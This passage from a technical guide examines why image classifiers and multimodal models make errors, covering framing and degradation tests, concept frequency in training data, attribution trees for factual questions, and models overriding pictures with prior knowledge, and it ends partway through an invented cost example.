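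Unusual poses can have the same effect. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people saw objects first in a brief flash and then for as long as they wanted. Some of the objects were rotated in ways that had made the EfficientNet classifier fail. Without a time limit, people found the task very easy and took two seconds on average. An image of a rotated object is therefore a poor example of lost evidence, though the image may still be non-prototypical.

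The viewing times are less precise for single pictures because only seven people saw each picture at each duration. If 40% of all people could recognise an object at a given duration, there would be a 29% chance that at least four of those seven would. Slow monitors also probably showed the shortest flashes for about twice the intended time. Comparing groups of pictures is safer than relying on one picture's score.

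Participants also have to know the classes. Someone who has never heard of a hirola will fail to identify one however long the picture stays up, even if the picture is clear. For animals like this, an investigator should recruit specialists, show them the pictures as the classifier receives them, after shrinking, and mix the failed pictures with ones it got right. Difficulty is a likely cause if the specialists need much longer for the failed pictures, and an unlikely one if they do equally well on both sets even in a brief flash. If they can't identify the animal at all, the picture probably no longer contains enough detail to do so, and the label is worth rechecking.

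### Enlarging and re-cropping the picture

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested how much framing matters. They enlarged or shrank each picture to 36 scales and took nine crops at each scale, centred on the cells of a three-by-three grid. This gave 324 versions of each picture. They counted a picture as solved if a network classified at least one version correctly.

AlexNet, a network from 2012, went from 56.2% to 90.0% accuracy on ImageNet. But 324 different random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the right one 32.4% of the time, and on ImageNet-A, which has only 200 classes, they would always include it. The researchers therefore also reported results for the 36 most useful crops.

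| Classifier | ImageNet, usual crop | ImageNet, any of 36 crops | ImageNet-A, usual crop | ImageNet-A, any of 36 crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.1% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 18.0% |
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 85.2% | 1.8% | 31.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 94.5% | 0.2% | 55.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 95.1% | 9.6% | 68.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 94.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% |

Taesiri and colleagues suggest that much of newer networks' progress may come from finding the right region of a picture rather than describing it better. The table only weakly supports this, because random guessing is too low a standard. Suppose a network can narrow a dog down to five similar breeds but can't tell those five apart, so it picks one at random for each crop. In 36 tries, it would pick the right breed at least once for 99.97% of pictures.

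The method also needs the correct labels to identify which crop was classified correctly. An investigator can avoid both problems by having someone draw a box around the object, classifying that one crop, and counting how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that models did 20–30% better on isolated objects than on whole scenes. The grey-surroundings and blurring tests described earlier can show whether such a gain comes from removing clutter or enlarging the object.

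An image generator can add plausible detail when it enlarges a picture, but it can't recover what the camera failed to record. Taesiri and colleagues used the generator GigaGAN to produce very high-resolution versions of their hardest pictures, then shrank these to each classifier's input size. The classifiers' accuracy fell slightly.

#### The pictures that no crop could solve

For 0.39% of ImageNet images, none of the ImageNet-trained networks that Taesiri and colleagues tested gave a correct label on any of the 324 crops. They sorted these images into four kinds. Some lacked information because of low light, blur, noise or an obstruction. Some showed the object in a rare form or pose. Others were illusions, such as a shadow that looks like a staircase. The rest showed several objects, but the answer key didn't include all of them, so these were label mistakes. The first three kinds correspond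 roughly to lost evidence, non-prototypical examples and evidence that fits two labels.

The researchers then built a test set, also called ImageNet-Hard, from pictures in several collections that one CLIP model got wrong in all 324 versions of each picture. It has 10,980 pictures after cleaning, though they estimate that 14.7% of the labels are still bad. In 2023 the best classifier they tested, an EfficientNet that takes pictures 800 pixels wide, scored 39.0%, compared with 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet. Classifiers with larger inputs tended to do better, as we would expect if shrinking a picture removes evidence, but they also differed in model size and training. None of the current multimodal models existed then, so the scores are weak evidence of what is hard now.

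### Degrading a clear picture until recognition fails

When no clearer picture of the object exists, the investigator can instead take clear pictures of the same class, gradually degrade them, and see when the classifier starts to fail.

Suppose CLIP labelled a dusk photograph of a hirola "cow". The investigator takes 100 daylight hirola pictures that CLIP gets right and darkens them in steps. CLIP still recognises 92 at the brightness of the dusk photograph and 55 at half that brightness, so darkness alone probably didn't cause the error. As a control, the investigator also makes a harmless change to the daylight pictures, such as saving them in another format. If CLIP gets three of those wrong, darkness accounts for only about five of the eight errors at the dusk photograph's brightness.

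The simulated damage has to resemble the real damage. A camera at dusk also produces noise and motion blur, so only darkening a daylight picture is too mild a test. It would be sensible to also match the blur and the animal's size, first separately and then together, because a classifier may classify images correctly with each problem alone but not with all of them.

Erol ran a small test of this kind in 2026 on two multimodal models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M. He blurred 100 pictures that both had originally handled correctly, and each model then failed on three. That result is compatible with a true loss of anywhere between about 1% and 8%, so it can't show that the two are equally robust. The tasks were answering questions and writing captions, and a caption counted as correct if it shared a single content word with the reference, so a model could lose a lot of detail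 and still pass. The blur was also fairly mild. At most, the test suggests that mild blur rarely destroys an answer that needs little detail. It didn't measure how blur affects finer distinctions, such as telling two antelopes apart.

Earlier results that Erol cites are a better guide. In a comparison of 84 CLIP models under ten kinds of image damage, the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur. In a separate test of multimodal models under 14 kinds of damage, accuracy on clean images was only weakly related to robustness. A team therefore can't infer from a model's accuracy on clean images how well it will classify images taken through a dirty lens.

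### Which properties accompany errors

Degrading pictures tests one property at a time. Recording many properties of every picture and comparing error rates is a quicker way to see which ones deserve a test. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) did this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. An annotator compared each picture with three typical members of its class and marked which of 16 factors differed, including pose, lighting, size, background, texture and whether something blocked the object. The annotator also described the main difference in words, and the researchers used this description to choose one top factor per picture.

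For each factor they computed an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1-\text{accuracy on pictures with the factor}}{1-\text{accuracy on all pictures}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the factor is as common among the errors as elsewhere. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratios for texture, blocked objects and subcategory (an unusual type within the class) were between 2.02 and 2.11. The model therefore misclassified about a third of the pictures with each of these factors, compared with 16% of pictures overall. Pose and brightness had ratios below 1.

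The data are too limited to show that darkness is harmless. Darkness was the top factor in only 123 pictures, and these only had to be darker than the three typical ones, so they may be much brighter than a camera-trap picture taken at dusk. Only 80 pictures had a blocking object as their top factor, so the ratio of 2.06 is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 1.4 to 2.7. Label mistakes also contribute, since the original labels were least accurate for the factors on which the models did worst.

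The 2,200 models in the study had similar weaknesses, whatever their design or training method. Models trained on more data were more accurate on every factor, which suggests that more data helps with partly hidden objects as well as unusual ones, as long as enough of the object is visible. Changing the training pictures had mixed effects. Varying their colours more strongly made a ResNet-50 better at handling changes in colour and brightness but worse at handling changes in pose.

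Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between the ImageNet-X factors and the time people need to recognise an object. This is partly because they cropped images around the object, which removes most of the background and makes small objects large. The typical pictures in ImageNet-X were also the ones a ResNet-50 had recognised most confidently, so the factors describe how an image differs from pictures that suited that network.

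### Drawings, reflections and text in current models

ReImageNet's annotators marked three properties that can make a picture unusual: the object is a drawing, toy or other imitation; it appears in a reflection; or identifying it requires reading text. In 2026, Volkov and colleagues compared accuracy on the marked pictures that had only one class.

| Model | All single-class pictures | Drawings and toys (410) | Reflections (228) | Text (284) |
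|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, multimodal language model | 77.9% | 75.6% | 75.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, multimodal language model | 76.0% | 74.6% | 77.2% | 91.6% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant), vision-language | 89.7% | 85.9% | 93.4% | 96.1% |
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.5% | 87.3% | 93.0% | 95.4% |
| EfficientNetV2, trained on ImageNet's labels | 88.8% | 79.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |

Every model did worse on drawings and toys. The multimodal language models' scores dropped least, from which Volkov and colleagues infer that learning from language helps models generalise to stylised pictures. The evidence for this is thin because, with 410 pictures, chance alone could move a score by about four points. GPT-5.4's drop of 2.3 points is therefore hard to distinguish from EVA-02's drop of 4.2, though EfficientNetV2's drop of nearly ten points is easier to tell apart. EVA-02 still recognised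 far more of the drawings and toys than GPT-5.4 did.

Some of these pictures are prototypical for their class. Every picture of a triceratops, for example, shows a drawing, model or sculpture, so any classifier will have learned the class from such pictures.

Reflections made little difference, and most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. Text had the largest effect. On pictures containing text, the multimodal language models gained between 9 and 16 points, while EfficientNetV2 lost 6.7. The text can name the object, which makes the picture easy for a model that can read. A sharper photograph wouldn't help a network that can't read, so its errors on these pictures belong under missing knowledge. Reading can also be a risk, since CLIP's response to text made it rely on a logo in pictures of trucks.

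### Why "hard" depends on the model

The same picture can be easy for GPT-5.4 and hard for EfficientNetV2, so comparing models on a test set built from one model's failures can be misleading. ResNet-50 and CLIP have almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 scores 0.2% and CLIP 71.3%. ResNet-50's score is so low because ImageNet-A consists of pictures that ResNet-50 networks got wrong. ViT-B/32, an ImageNet-trained network whose failures weren't used to select the pictures, scores 9.6% and is a fairer comparison for CLIP.

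The order is reversed on ImageNet-Hard. CLIP's failures determined which images were selected, and CLIP scores 1.9%, while ViT-B/32 scores 18.5% and even AlexNet scores 7.3%. If either set measured difficulty alone, the same model should have done better on both.

A test set made up of images that a classifier got wrong mixes together all the causes of its failures. Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 camera-trap pictures wrong, 400 because they are dark, 300 because it relies on troughs and 300 because it hasn't learned the species. A second classifier also fails on all the dark pictures, but it doesn't rely on troughs and has learned the species, so it scores 60% on this "hard" set. A team could easily misread that score as evidence that the second classifier handles dark pictures better.

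Framing also matters in ImageNet-A. Taesiri and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's score from 0.09% to 14.58% just by enlarging each picture and keeping the centre. Any change would probably have raised a score so near zero, but the position of the crop mattered too. When they allowed many scales at one position, the score was 46.5% at the centre and between 21% and 28% at the other eight positions. Some of these pictures were evidently hard for ResNet-50 because the object was too small in the usual crop.

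Comparing many models helps only if they differ substantially. Peychev and colleagues cite research showing that independently trained models share more errors than expected from their accuracy. Other work they cite found that errors vary more when models are trained on different datasets or with different objectives, and that fine-tuning reduces this variety. A useful panel might therefore include an ImageNet-trained network, a vision-language model without fine-tuning, and a multimodal language model. If all three give unrelated wrong answers, a reasonable first guess is that the image lacks the evidence needed to identify the object. If they all give the same wrong answer, the cause is more likely to be a cue they all rely on, a similar-looking class or a wrong label.

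Across 962 models, Peychev and colleagues found that performance on non-prototypical examples did not correlate strongly with overall accuracy, unlike performance on every other error type. They conclude that these examples are not inherently hard for all models, which seems to contradict the idea that some pictures are just harder. On ImageNet-A, by contrast, scores rose rapidly once a model's ImageNet accuracy passed 80%.

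How the pictures were chosen may explain much of this difference. ImageNet-A contains images that older networks got wrong, so better models had plenty of room to improve. The 36 non-prototypical examples came from the failures of two very accurate models. Similarly accurate models will probably fail on many of the same ones, while a weaker model that makes different errors may get some right. This would hide a correlation even if unusual objects were generally harder. The finding is a good reason not to assume that a more accurate model will handle unusual stoves better, but 36 pictures can't rule that out.

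A team that wants to measure how its classifier copes with difficult pictures should choose them by measured brightness and blur, the size of the object, or how long specialists need to name it, rather than by the classifier's mistakes. The sample should include pictures the classifier gets right. If it misses a small, dark hirola but recognises most others that are just as small and dark, the darkness and size don't explain the error.

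## Testing whether a classifier lacks the knowledge it needs

If a classifier also misses hirolas that are large, sharp and well lit, whatever the background, it may never have learned what a hirola looks like. The test is to supply the missing knowledge, and what to supply depends on why it is missing.

### How knowledge gaps arise

The commonest source is rarity. Few people photograph hirolas, so a model trained on web pictures meets very few of them.

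A model's training data can also include pictures of an object without its name. If a photographer captions a picture of a hirola "morning at the waterhole", nothing in that example helps CLIP connect the animal with the word "hirola". CC-3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures, has no proper names in its captions. A model trained only on CC-3M could be given many pictures of the Eiffel Tower and learn only to label it a tower.

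Or the model may recognise the usual form of an object but not a regional one. A model that learned "stove" from gas and electric cookers may fail to identify a clay hearth with a pot on top. Finally, the classifier may have no label for the object, as in the out-of-vocabulary errors.

### Accuracy and the frequency of a concept

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in its training data. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly class names and nouns, from 27 existing tests. For each concept, they counted an image-caption pair only if the caption contained the concept's words and an image-tagging program also found the concept in the picture. They then compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models trained on 3 million to 400 million pairs.

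Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$A(f) \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Here f is the number of training pairs that show the concept, and a and b depend on the model and the test. If b is 8 points, going from 100 pairs to 1,000 adds 8 points and takes 900 more pairs. Gaining another 8 points means going from 1,000 pairs to 10,000, which takes 9,000 more.

The tagging program could have produced some of this trend, because it will miss many pictures of things that are hard to recognise. Those things will then look rare, and CLIP will do badly on them too. But the trend also appeared when the researchers counted captions alone. To check whether common concepts did well only because the training data contained near-copies of the test pictures, they removed the 50 million pairs most similar to those pictures from a collection of 200 million, and the trend remained.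 It also held for models trained on 30 million generated pictures with generated captions, whose mix of concepts differs from the web's.

The line describes averages over groups of concepts, so it predicts little about any single one. For example, a rare animal with a very distinctive shape may be easy to learn from a few pictures. The line also shows only a correlation. Rare names often belong to things with many lookalikes, which could also make them hard to classify. A more direct test would train two models on data that differ only in the number of hirola pictures.

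The same difficulty affects Let It Wag!, a test set that Udandarao and colleagues built from the 290 concepts they found least often. It has about 130,000 pictures of concepts such as eggnog, wormsnakes and tropical kingbirds. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Some of that drop must come from similarity rather than rarity, since a tropical kingbird looks much like other kingbirds. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for models that did better on ImageNet.

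More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the training collections, relative to the collections' size. Concept frequencies also correlated between collections at 0.63 to 0.97, even though the collections were gathered and filtered in different ways. Replacing one web-trained CLIP model with another is therefore a poor test of missing knowledge, because both probably lack knowledge of the same animals.

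The captions may also not match the pictures. Udandarao and colleagues found no concept shared by the picture and its caption in 5% of the pairs in one collection and 36% in another. An investigator who can search a model's training captions should therefore count mentions of "hirola" and also look at some of the pictures. A very low count is a good reason to start with the tests for missing knowledge, but it doesn't establish the cause of any particular error.

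### Fine-grained knowledge in multimodal language models

A multimodal language model can also lack knowledge that its own image encoder has. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) tested 15 such models on ImageNet and on collections of flowers, pets and food. Each question offered five names, made up of the correct one and the four wrong ones that a separate CLIP model scored highest. The shortened list keeps most of the difficulty of the full one. On flowers, one CLIP model scored 75.2% with all 102 names and 78.3% with five.

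Scores on general questions about pictures were a poor measure of this kind of knowledge. CogVLM-Chat and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-13B both averaged nearly 48% on general tests, but on the fine-grained tests CogVLM-Chat scored 77.3% and LLaVA-NeXT scored 58.1%. Every model compared with its own image encoder did worse than the encoder. Molmo scored 68.4%, while its CLIP encoder scored 86.7% when it matched pictures to names directly. Qwen2-VL, the best of the 15 models, scored only 4.6 points below its encoder.

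To find out which training choices matter, the researchers trained their own versions of LLaVA-1.5. Such a model has an image encoder, a language model, and a small connector that turns the encoder's output into input for the language model. It is usually trained first to write captions, with only the connector changing, and then to follow instructions. Each row below adds one change to the row above, except the last, which shows a finished model for comparison.

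| Version | Fine-grained tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| No caption training | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| Caption training added | 57.9% | 41.2% |
| Stronger language model | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| Stronger image encoder | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| Language model also trained on captions | 73.4% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.9% | 62.4% |

The stronger language model helped on both the fine-grained and the general tests. The other changes helped mainly with fine-grained recognition, and the last one hardly affected the general score. The stronger encoder wasn't much use without the caption stage, raising the fine-grained score by 2.8 points but lowering the general score by 2.5. The models nearly always answered in the required format, so better formatting doesn't explain the gains.

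Small differences are less reliable. The researchers' own copy of LLaVA-1.5 scored 57.9% and the released model scored 59.3%, although both followed the same recipe. That 1.4-point gap makes it hard to interpret the comparison of caption quality, in which detailed human descriptions did 1.6 points worse than captions from the web. Still, better captions clearly didn't produce a large gain at this scale of under a million pictures.

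Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the amount of training data. Qwen2-VL was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text or image), thousands of times more than their versions. They lacked the resources to test this explanation, but it fits the finding on concept frequency, since a larger set of captioned pictures includes more examples of rare concepts.

Comparing a multimodal model with its encoder is an easy test. If the model calls a hirola a cow and its encoder can be run separately with text labels, an investigator can use the encoder to classify the same picture. If the encoder's top label is "hirola", the system contains the necessary knowledge and the language model isn't using it, as in the earlier experiment on LLaVA's internal features.

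### Regional gaps

Studies of regional knowledge are consistent with the frequency counts. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 16 vision-language models by Liu and others. The models classified and described Western concepts well but described concepts from Asia and Africa poorly. Two other groups reported similar results. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute this to rarity in the training data, which is plausible, but concepts from different regions may also differ in difficulty.

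An investigator can reduce that problem by comparing pictures of one class from several places, but the surroundings still change along with the object. Suppose a classifier recognises 85 of 100 stoves photographed in city kitchens and 50 of 100 clay stoves photographed in village kitchens. Covering the background of the village photos with grey raises the second figure to 55. Adding "or a clay hearth with a pot on top" to the label text for "stove" raises it to 78 without lowering accuracy on the other classes. Most of the gap then comes from missing knowledge of this kind of stove, and little from the unfamiliar kitchen.

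### Supplying the missing knowledge

These tests are best run first on clear pictures of the class, so that darkness and blur can't interfere, and then on the picture the classifier got wrong.

**Swapping the name.** If the training captions seldom contain "hirola", one test is to replace that label with another name the captions may contain, such as "Hunter's antelope". Suppose this raises the number of hirola pictures CLIP classifies correctly from 20 to 65 out of 100. Some of the gain may come from the common word "antelope", which may also lead CLIP to give the new label to other species. Suppose the number correct on 100 pictures of topi, a similar antelope, falls from 90 to 60. CLIP has then gained only 15 correct answers over the 200 pictures. A fair test also changes "topi" to "topi antelope". If CLIP then does well on both species, the rare name was the problem.

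**Adding a description.** A longer text can change CLIP's answer regardless of its content, so the investigator should also try a false description of the same length, such as one that mentions straight horns and a striped coat. If the false description works equally well, the true one didn't help by supplying knowledge. If the true description fails, that proves little, because CLIP may not know what "lyre-shaped" means either.

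For multimodal models, it matters which detail is supplied. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied four "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They took questions that a model answered correctly in some of eight attempts but not all, so it evidently had the knowledge. For each question, they took one failed attempt, cut the reasoning just before the first wrong name, inserted a sentence and let the model continue. A general description of the picture raised the share of right answers by 2.1 points. A distinctive clue, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised it by 13.3 points. When they inserted the sentence after the wrong name instead, the clue still raised the share by 7.2 points, but the general description did not raise it.

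The clues may have helped partly through their text alone, because the researchers kept a clue only if another language model could name the subject from it without the picture. So an investigator who gives a multimodal model a description of a hirola with its image should also give it the same description with a blank image. If the model answers "hirola" both times, the description was enough to identify the animal, and the test doesn't show whether the model could match the description to the animal in the picture.

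**Adding a reference picture** is the only one of these tests that works for a network with fixed outputs. The investigator computes feature vectors for a few labelled pictures of hirolas and of each lookalike species, then checks which group is closest to the misclassified picture. The reference pictures should come from other cameras, since two pictures of the same trough may have similar vectors even if they show different animals. If the hirolas are closest, the network already represents the animal and lacks only a connection to the name. If another species is closer, the network may not represent the difference, or the few examples may be poor ones.

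**Naming the object** reveals the answer in ordinary classification, but it is useful when the label depends on a fact about the object, such as whether a species is native to the area. If a model answers "Where does this animal live?" wrongly for a picture of a hirola, the investigator can ask "Where does the hirola live?" A correct answer shows that the model had the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture.

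### A tree of tests for factual questions

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues combined several of these tests into a fixed sequence, which they call an attribution tree. They ran it on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. The questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings came from PopVQA, and those about plants and animals came from a set based on iNaturalist.

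Before the tests, they removed yes/no questions and questions that offered a choice. They also dropped any question that at least one model could still answer when the picture was replaced with a white canvas. This left 4,863 of 6,300 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 of 4,400 from iNaturalist.

1. The recognition check asks whether the picture shows the right thing by name, for example "Is this a pale tussock moth?" It then asks the same question with three wrong names, drawn at random from the same broad type, so that one mammal replaces another. The model passes if it answers yes to the right name and no to all three distractors. Otherwise the outcome is "unknown entity".
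2. A separate branch covers poor pictures. The researchers took pictures that a model had recognised and gradually added blur, noise, compression and loss of resolution. If recognition failed at some point, they labelled that version a "visual-evidence failure".
3. If the model recognised the subject in the original picture, it answers the factual question. A language model compares its answer with the answer key, and a match counts as "success".
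4. If the answer is wrong, the model gets a question that names the subject, such as "What year was Tom Cruise born?" in place of "What year was this actor born?" The picture stays in view. A correct answer now means "unrecallable fact", and another wrong one means "unknown fact".

One model placed the pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia, on the east coast of North America. The model passed the first check, because it answered yes when asked if the picture showed that moth. It also placed Mukden Palace in Beijing, though the palace is in Shenyang. When asked about the name, it misidentified the palace as the more famous Forbidden City.

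The table gives the range across the four models, as shares of all questions. It leaves out the artificially damaged pictures, whose number the researchers chose.

| Outcome | iNaturalist | PopVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Success | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% |

Unknown facts were usually the largest group. When a model passed the recognition check but answered wrongly, naming the subject corrected 17% to 30% of the errors on iNaturalist and 28% to 36% on PopVQA.

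The recognition check catches most guessing, since a model that answered yes or no at random would pass only once in 16 tries, but it is much less likely to catch a model that confuses the subject with lookalikes. For a hirola, the three distractors might be a seal, a bat and a squirrel, and a model that had learned only what antelopes look like would reject all three. Even if one in ten of the possible distractors were similar enough for the model to mistake for a hirola, it would still pass 73% of the time (0.9³). Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass when it has learned the subject too coarsely, and they present the outcomes as diagnostic labels rather than proven causes. A team could make the check stricter by choosing the most similar species as distractors.

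They also tried to predict the outcomes from a model's internal features before it answered, which would make the tests unnecessary. The best predictor averaged 53.5 at distinguishing facts a model lacks from facts it has but can't recall, where chance is 49.8 and perfect is 100. Investigators therefore still have to run the tests to find out whether a model has a fact.

Another predictor seemed far better, scoring 97.0, against 31.4 for chance, at telling pictures that had become unrecognisable from pictures of unknown subjects. But every picture in the first group had artificial damage and none in the second did, so the predictor may have used the damage as a spurious cue without representing anything about what the model could recognise.

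### Do models fail to recognise the object or lack the fact?

Min and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They gave their four thinking models 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, another collection in which the picture shows the subject and the question asks for a fact about it. A language model read each wrong answer with its reasoning and judged that the models had misidentified the subject in an average of 76.3% of the wrong answers. When given the subject's name instead of the picture, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. Min and colleagues conclude that recognition limits these models more than factual knowledge does.

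In the attribution tree, by contrast, unknown entities account for at most 31% of any model's failures on either collection. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues | Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL | Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8, Muse Glimmer |
| Reasoning before the answer | Short or none | Long |
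| Questions | Famous subjects and species | Named subjects such as landmarks and paintings |
| Questions answerable without the picture | Removed | Not removed |
| What counts as recognition | Yes to the right name, no to three others | The right subject identified in the reasoning |
| Naming the subject | Picture kept | Picture replaced by the name |

The studies conflict partly because they define recognition differently. Suppose a model mistakes a hirola for a topi and so names the wrong country. Min and colleagues' study classes this as misrecognition. The same model may still pass the attribution tree's recognition test by answering yes to "hirola" and no to the seal, the bat and the squirrel. If it then answers correctly when the question names the hirola, the tree classes the original error as an unrecallable fact. Some of the tree's unrecallable facts are therefore probably misrecognitions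 by Min and colleagues' definition.

Reclassifying them doesn't remove the conflict, though. Naming the subject corrected about 65% of all the wrong answers in Min and colleagues' study (0.763 × 0.849). In the attribution tree, naming the subject could have corrected at most 54% of any model's failures on PopVQA and 48% on iNaturalist, even if it had worked for every unknown entity. The remaining failures are unknown facts, which the models got wrong even when given the name.

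The remaining difference must come from the questions and the models, but we can't tell how much each contributes because neither study used the other's models or questions. Facts about obscure moths may be harder to know than facts about famous buildings. The newer models may have learned more facts, or long reasoning may help them recall the ones they have. Showing the image with the question could also have mattered, since a hirola that looks like a topi might mislead a model even when the question names the hirola. Running one model on both sets of questions, with both definitions, would settle much of this.

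The white-canvas filter also matters. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models Min and colleagues tested, answered 55.9% of the ViQuAE questions correctly but named the subject of the same pictures only 41.6% of the time. It must have answered many questions correctly without being able to name the subject, presumably by guessing or using hints in the wording. A correct factual answer is therefore weak evidence of recognition unless the investigator has first checked that the model can't answer the question without the picture.

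The evidence suggests that the older models do lack facts, mostly about species, while the newer ones fail to identify the subject. The second problem matters more for ordinary classification, where identifying the subject is the whole task.

The 76.3% of errors classed as misrecognition may not all come from missing knowledge, because a spurious cue or a difficult picture can also produce a wrong answer. In some cases the models evidently knew the subject, since they named it correctly in other attempts. Min and colleagues also trained two smaller models to look for distinctive details, using pictures of subjects that didn't appear in the tests. Their average recognition scores rose by 1.9 and 2.1 points. The models must already have known the additional subjects they recognized after this training, but the small gain leaves most of their recognition errors unexplained. Min and colleagues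 cite a study of one of their test sets which found that rarer subjects were harder, as the frequency counts would predict.

### When prior knowledge overrides the picture

Extensive knowledge of a subject can also cause a model to make mistakes. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini by altering images of familiar things and asking the models to count their parts. For instance, one image showed a puma with a fifth leg, and another showed the Adidas logo with a fourth stripe.

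All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched what is normally true. They counted the legs of altered animals correctly only 2.12% of the time. The overall average overstates their ability, because one of the seven tasks consists of yes/no questions about optical illusions, on which guessing scores 50%. On the five tasks about familiar animals, logos, flags, chess pieces and game boards, the average was 9.2%.

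The perfect scores on unaltered pictures show that the models had learned how many legs a puma has, but not that they could count legs, since a model that only recognized the animal would also answer "four". Another task gives some evidence of how well they could count. It used grids of dots or tally marks, made from scratch, in which one cell broke the pattern. Outside knowledge couldn't suggest an answer, but the models still counted the marks in the odd cell correctly only 22.44% of the time, often giving the number that the surrounding pattern implied.

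Removing the background gives more information. The third column of figures below is 100% minus the first two, so it is approximate.

| Pictures | Correct | Wrong, but normally true | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, with background | 17.05% | 75.70% | 7% |
| Altered, background removed | 38.14% | 35.12% | 27% |

Without the background, the models gave the usual number less than half as often. But only about half of the changed answers became correct, and the rest were different wrong numbers. Prior knowledge was overriding what the picture showed, and the models were also weak at counting.

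Information about the number of legs was probably available to the models. A simple classifier trained on the features of image encoders identified leg counts with 95.26% accuracy. The encoders of the five commercial models aren't public, so this result presumably comes from other models, and the classifier could have detected traces of the editing instead of the extra leg. Instructions to double-check or to rely only on the picture helped very little. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some of the questions, but accuracy fell again when the reasoning went on longer.

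When the researchers printed the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped logo, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points. If naming the object corrects the answer, the model hadn't recognised it, but if naming it makes the answer worse, the model is probably relying on what it learned about the object instead of on the picture. The second failure is closer to a spurious correlation than to missing knowledge, because the model uses the animal's identity as a cue for the number of legs.

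These models date from 2025 or earlier, but later tests showed the same problem. Vo, Dang and colleagues report similar errors from GPT-5 and Grok 4. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested models on ordinary and altered pictures of objects, clothing and brain scans. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the ordinary pictures to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Each question about a picture began with a reminder of what is normally true, so the drop may be larger than with a neutral question.

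They also gave the models enlarged views of the altered part. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but had little effect on several open models, or made them worse. So when a close-up fails to correct an answer, the model may still have seen the evidence clearly and answered from memory.

These errors matter when someone is looking for exceptions. Biologists looking for animals injured by snares might ask a model how many legs each hirola in their pictures has. If the model always answers "four", it will be right about nearly every animal but wrong about every one missing a leg. To test for this, the biologists need pictures of three-legged hirolas, real or edited, a question that doesn't mention the usual number, and a control with an unfamiliar object, such as a stool with three or five legs. If the model counts the stool's legs correctly but not the hirola's, its knowledge of hirolas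 is the more likely cause. If it fails on both, it may just be bad at counting.

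## Judging what each kind of error costs in deployment

The harm an error does depends first on how people use the answer. A model that always answers "four legs" does little harm when people are counting hirolas, but a lot when they are searching for snared ones, which may have lost a leg. The cause of the error also matters, because it affects whom the errors harm, whether the classifier's confidence gives warning, what happens when conditions change, and whether someone can provoke the error on purpose.

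| | Spurious correlation | Difficult image | Missing world knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the errors | Those who appear without the usual cue, or beside a misleading one | Those photographed in poor conditions | Those who depend on the unfamiliar classes |
| Does confidence give warning? | Often not | Usually, but less reliably when the damage is of a new kind | Sometimes; a closed label list can still produce a confident answer |
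| What happens when conditions change | Errors can jump at a site where the cue is rare | Errors rise with the share of poor pictures | Errors rise with the share of unfamiliar classes |
| Can someone provoke the error? | Yes, by adding or removing the cue | Yes, by spoiling the view, which people may notice | Yes, by presenting something unfamiliar |

### An invented example with 500 errors per classifier

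The numbers in this example are invented. Three classifiers each label 10,000 camera-trap pictures and make 500 errors, an error rate of 5%.

One classifier relies on grass in the background. It makes 450 errors on the 600 pictures without grass and 50 on the other 9,400. Another has trouble with dark and blurred pictures. It makes 400 errors on the 1,000 pictures of that kind and 100 on the rest. The last has never learned ten of the species. It mislabels all 450 pictures of them and makes 50 errors on the other 9,550.

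Each classifier therefore has a weak group of pictures. If that group makes up a share q of all pictures, the error rate is

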